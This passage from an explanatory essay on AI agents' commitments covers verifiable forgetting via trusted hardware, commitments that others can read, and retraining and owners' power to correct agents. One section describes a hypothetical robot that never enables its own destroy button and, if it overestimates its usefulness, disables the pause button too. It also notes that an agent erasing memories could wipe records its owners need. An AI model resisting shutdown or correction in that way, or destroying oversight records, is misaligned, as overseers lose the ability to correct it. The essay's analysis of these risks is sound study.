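Their clearest example, which they credit to Wei Dai, is a shop that may sell the same product to the same customer today and tomorrow. The customer's value for it is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers a sale today, it knows the customer values the product highly, so it raises the price tomorrow. The customer foresees this and is more reluctant to buy today. A shop that forgets the sale has no reason to change its price.

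The next table adds the customer's average gain, and a shop that secretly keeps its memory while the customer believes it has forgotten.

| Shop | Price today | Price tomorrow | Shop's average revenue | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers | 0.30 | 0.60 after a sale, otherwise 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Forgets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pretends to forget | 0.50 | 0.50 after a sale, otherwise 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

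(The sum that Schlegel and Sun print for the shop that remembers swaps two probabilities and would give 0.39, but their answer of 0.45 is correct.)

Forgetting raises the shop's revenue by 11%, as much as a binding promise to keep the price at 0.50 would. But the customer loses more than the shop gains, so their combined payoff falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Schlegel and Sun present forgetting mainly as a way to make dealings more efficient, but in this example it helps only the agent that forgets.

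The last row shows why the customer needs proof. A shop that secretly remembers can offer a discount tomorrow to anyone who didn't buy today. Once customers expect this, many will wait. Someone who values the product at 0.60 gains 0.20 by buying on both days at 0.50, but 0.35 by waiting for the discount.

Forgetting can also make trade in information possible. A buyer won't pay for information without inspecting it, but has no need to pay once it has seen it. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in his work on the economics of invention. In Schlegel and Sun's solution, the buyer pays in advance, inspects the information, and then either keeps it or forgets it and gets a refund. A buyer that finds the information worth more than the price will keep it, because it can't use what it has forgotten.

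In haggling, forgetting works more like a threat. Suppose a buyer and a seller each hold out, hoping the other will give in first. A buyer that visibly keeps forgetting how long it has waited can't become convinced that the seller is stubborn. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the buyer never gives in, so the seller does. They assume that only the buyer can forget. If both sides could, each would want to be the only one that forgets, as with the drivers in chicken.

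Forgetting can weaken other agents' commitments too. A gang that extorts one business after another may carry out its threats to build a reputation. If the gang can see that all the owners forget what it has done, attacking one owner no longer frightens the next, and the gang does better to accept small payments. One owner forgetting alone wouldn't help, because the gang would still want to frighten the others.

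### What the hardware has to guarantee

A person can't prove that they have forgotten a secret. To let software prove it, Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, the sealed processor areas that could also verify a country's delegate. An agent in a sealed area could receive the secret, reach a decision and erase the secret before anything but the decision leaves. They cite tests in which similar protection slowed language models on specialised chips by no more than 7%. They also discuss one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets, but practical versions need trusted hardware too.

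This works only under several conditions:

- The hardware is genuine, and nobody can extract its contents.
- The secret never exists outside the sealed area, where somebody could copy it.
- Nobody can replace the code after the other side has inspected it.
- The agent's final answer doesn't reveal the secret. A refusal to buy a house may be harmless, but an unusually high offer could suggest that there is oil under it.

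Schlegel and Sun ran no experiments, so their results show what forgetting could achieve if these conditions held. An agent that erases what it saw may also erase the records its owners would need to investigate a mistake.

### Commitments that others can read

Others can respond to a commitment only if they understand what the agent will do. Publishing an agent's code may not be enough, because someone with a copy of a large neural network can check whether it has changed but can't easily tell from it how the agent will act in a new situation. Teammates in reinforcement learning instead work out what to expect by watching the agent many times, which someone who meets it only once can't do.

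Short, simple commitments are easier to read but cover less. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options their robot should offer a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, someone who chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time should get about eight options, even though they would then choose correctly only 56% of the time. Eight still scores best on their measure because the person has more goals within reach. A designer who cared more about avoiding misunderstandings would offer fewer options.

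An advantage of forgetting is that others need to know what the agent has erased and what it wants, but don't need a description of everything it will do.

### Copies, updates and retraining

A software agent can have many copies, and binding one doesn't bind the rest. An owner could show other players a copy that has forgotten a secret while another copy still uses that secret. To make the commitment hold, the owner has to bind every copy that could act in the same situation, or prove that there are no others.

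Updates raise a similar problem. A sealed processor can prove which version of a model it is running, so others can detect an update the next time they check. But this doesn't help someone who has already relied on the old version. A customer who paid in advance, for example, needs the commitment to last until the agent delivers.

Further training can undo a commitment even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a leader is committed to B in the two-by-two game. If its owner keeps training it to earn more against followers that play R, it will learn to switch to T. The warehouse company doesn't have this problem, because saving space is its best response once its partner saves space too. A commitment therefore needs protection from further training if the agent could earn more by breaking it.

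### Mistakes that a commitment locks in

Committing can leave an agent worse off if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the robot in the button example thinks people press the right button 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. It commits because it expects X to be 1.62, but the real value is 0.72, which is worse than if it had done task A. An uncommitted robot could change its approach when it noticed the mistakes, but the committed one has to keep obeying the buttons.

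Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give their robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of human behaviour. Their theorem does not protect against this. Under the theorem, the robot should commit to a whole policy at the start, when it has had the least chance to discover errors in its model.

Asking for confirmation reduces the harm from some mistakes. In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is fairly patient. The robot does best by asking for confirmation twice before acting, which raises the person's chance of success, discounted for delay, from 0.90 to 0.99. But confirmation only catches the person's slips, so it doesn't help if the robot has misunderstood what task A will do.

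### Keeping the power to correct an agent

The owners of an AI agent need to be able to stop it or retrain it if it behaves badly. If they can't lift one of its commitments, they lose this power over whatever the commitment covers. But if they can lift it whenever they like, others have to predict when they will. Owners who want the same things as their agent will lift the commitment exactly when the agent would regret keeping it. A threat to retaliate then won't deter an attack, because the owners would call off the retaliation once the attack had happened.

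Heitzig and Potham's robot shows that an agent may have reason not to leave this choice to people, even if its goal is to empower them. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. It usually enables only the pause button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, an active robot gives a person X = 100 and expects the person to press each available button 1% of the time, and it never enables the destroy button. If it estimates that the person would have almost no power without it, it disables the pause button too. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would therefore resist correction when people most needed to correct it.

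One response is to make commitments narrow. The robot's promise about two buttons leaves its owners free to change everything else it does. Another is to let commitments expire. The warehouse company only needs to stay bound until its partner has adapted, but an employer has to keep its hiring rule until it has dealt with everyone who relied on it. If a commitment is set to expire too early, others will ignore it from the start.

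Owners could also agree that they can lift a commitment only with the consent of the agent it was meant to influence. This works well for promises. A lazy worker who might get a job under the employer's rule won't agree to let the employer drop the rule. In the two-by-two game, the follower won't release the leader from B, because the follower's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

But threats don't work if they can be cancelled by joint consent. After an attack, both sides do better if the victim concedes than if it retaliates. The attacker can therefore expect both to agree to cancel the retaliation, and the threat doesn't deter it. The leader in Stackelberg's model would have the same problem, because once the follower has chosen its output, both firms earn more if the leader cuts its own.

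When an agent binds itself to carry out a threat, an independent inspector could have the power to release it, but only if there is evidence of a mistake. With the same 10% risk of a mistaken attack as before, a defender bound to retaliate every time has an expected payoff of 1.70. This rises to 1.78 if an inspector recognises 80% of the mistaken attacks and cancels the retaliation. The inspector could also wrongly excuse a fifth of deliberate attacks without weakening deterrence, because attackers would still face an 80% chance of retaliation, and a one-in-three chance is enough to deter them.

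The objection is that attackers can exploit any escape clause. If they can disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, they face only a 20% chance of retaliation. Their expected payoff is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so they gain by attacking. To keep the threat credible, the inspector has to refuse to excuse at least a third of these disguised attacks. If it can't tell them from real accidents, it has to let the agent retaliate against the same share of real accidents.
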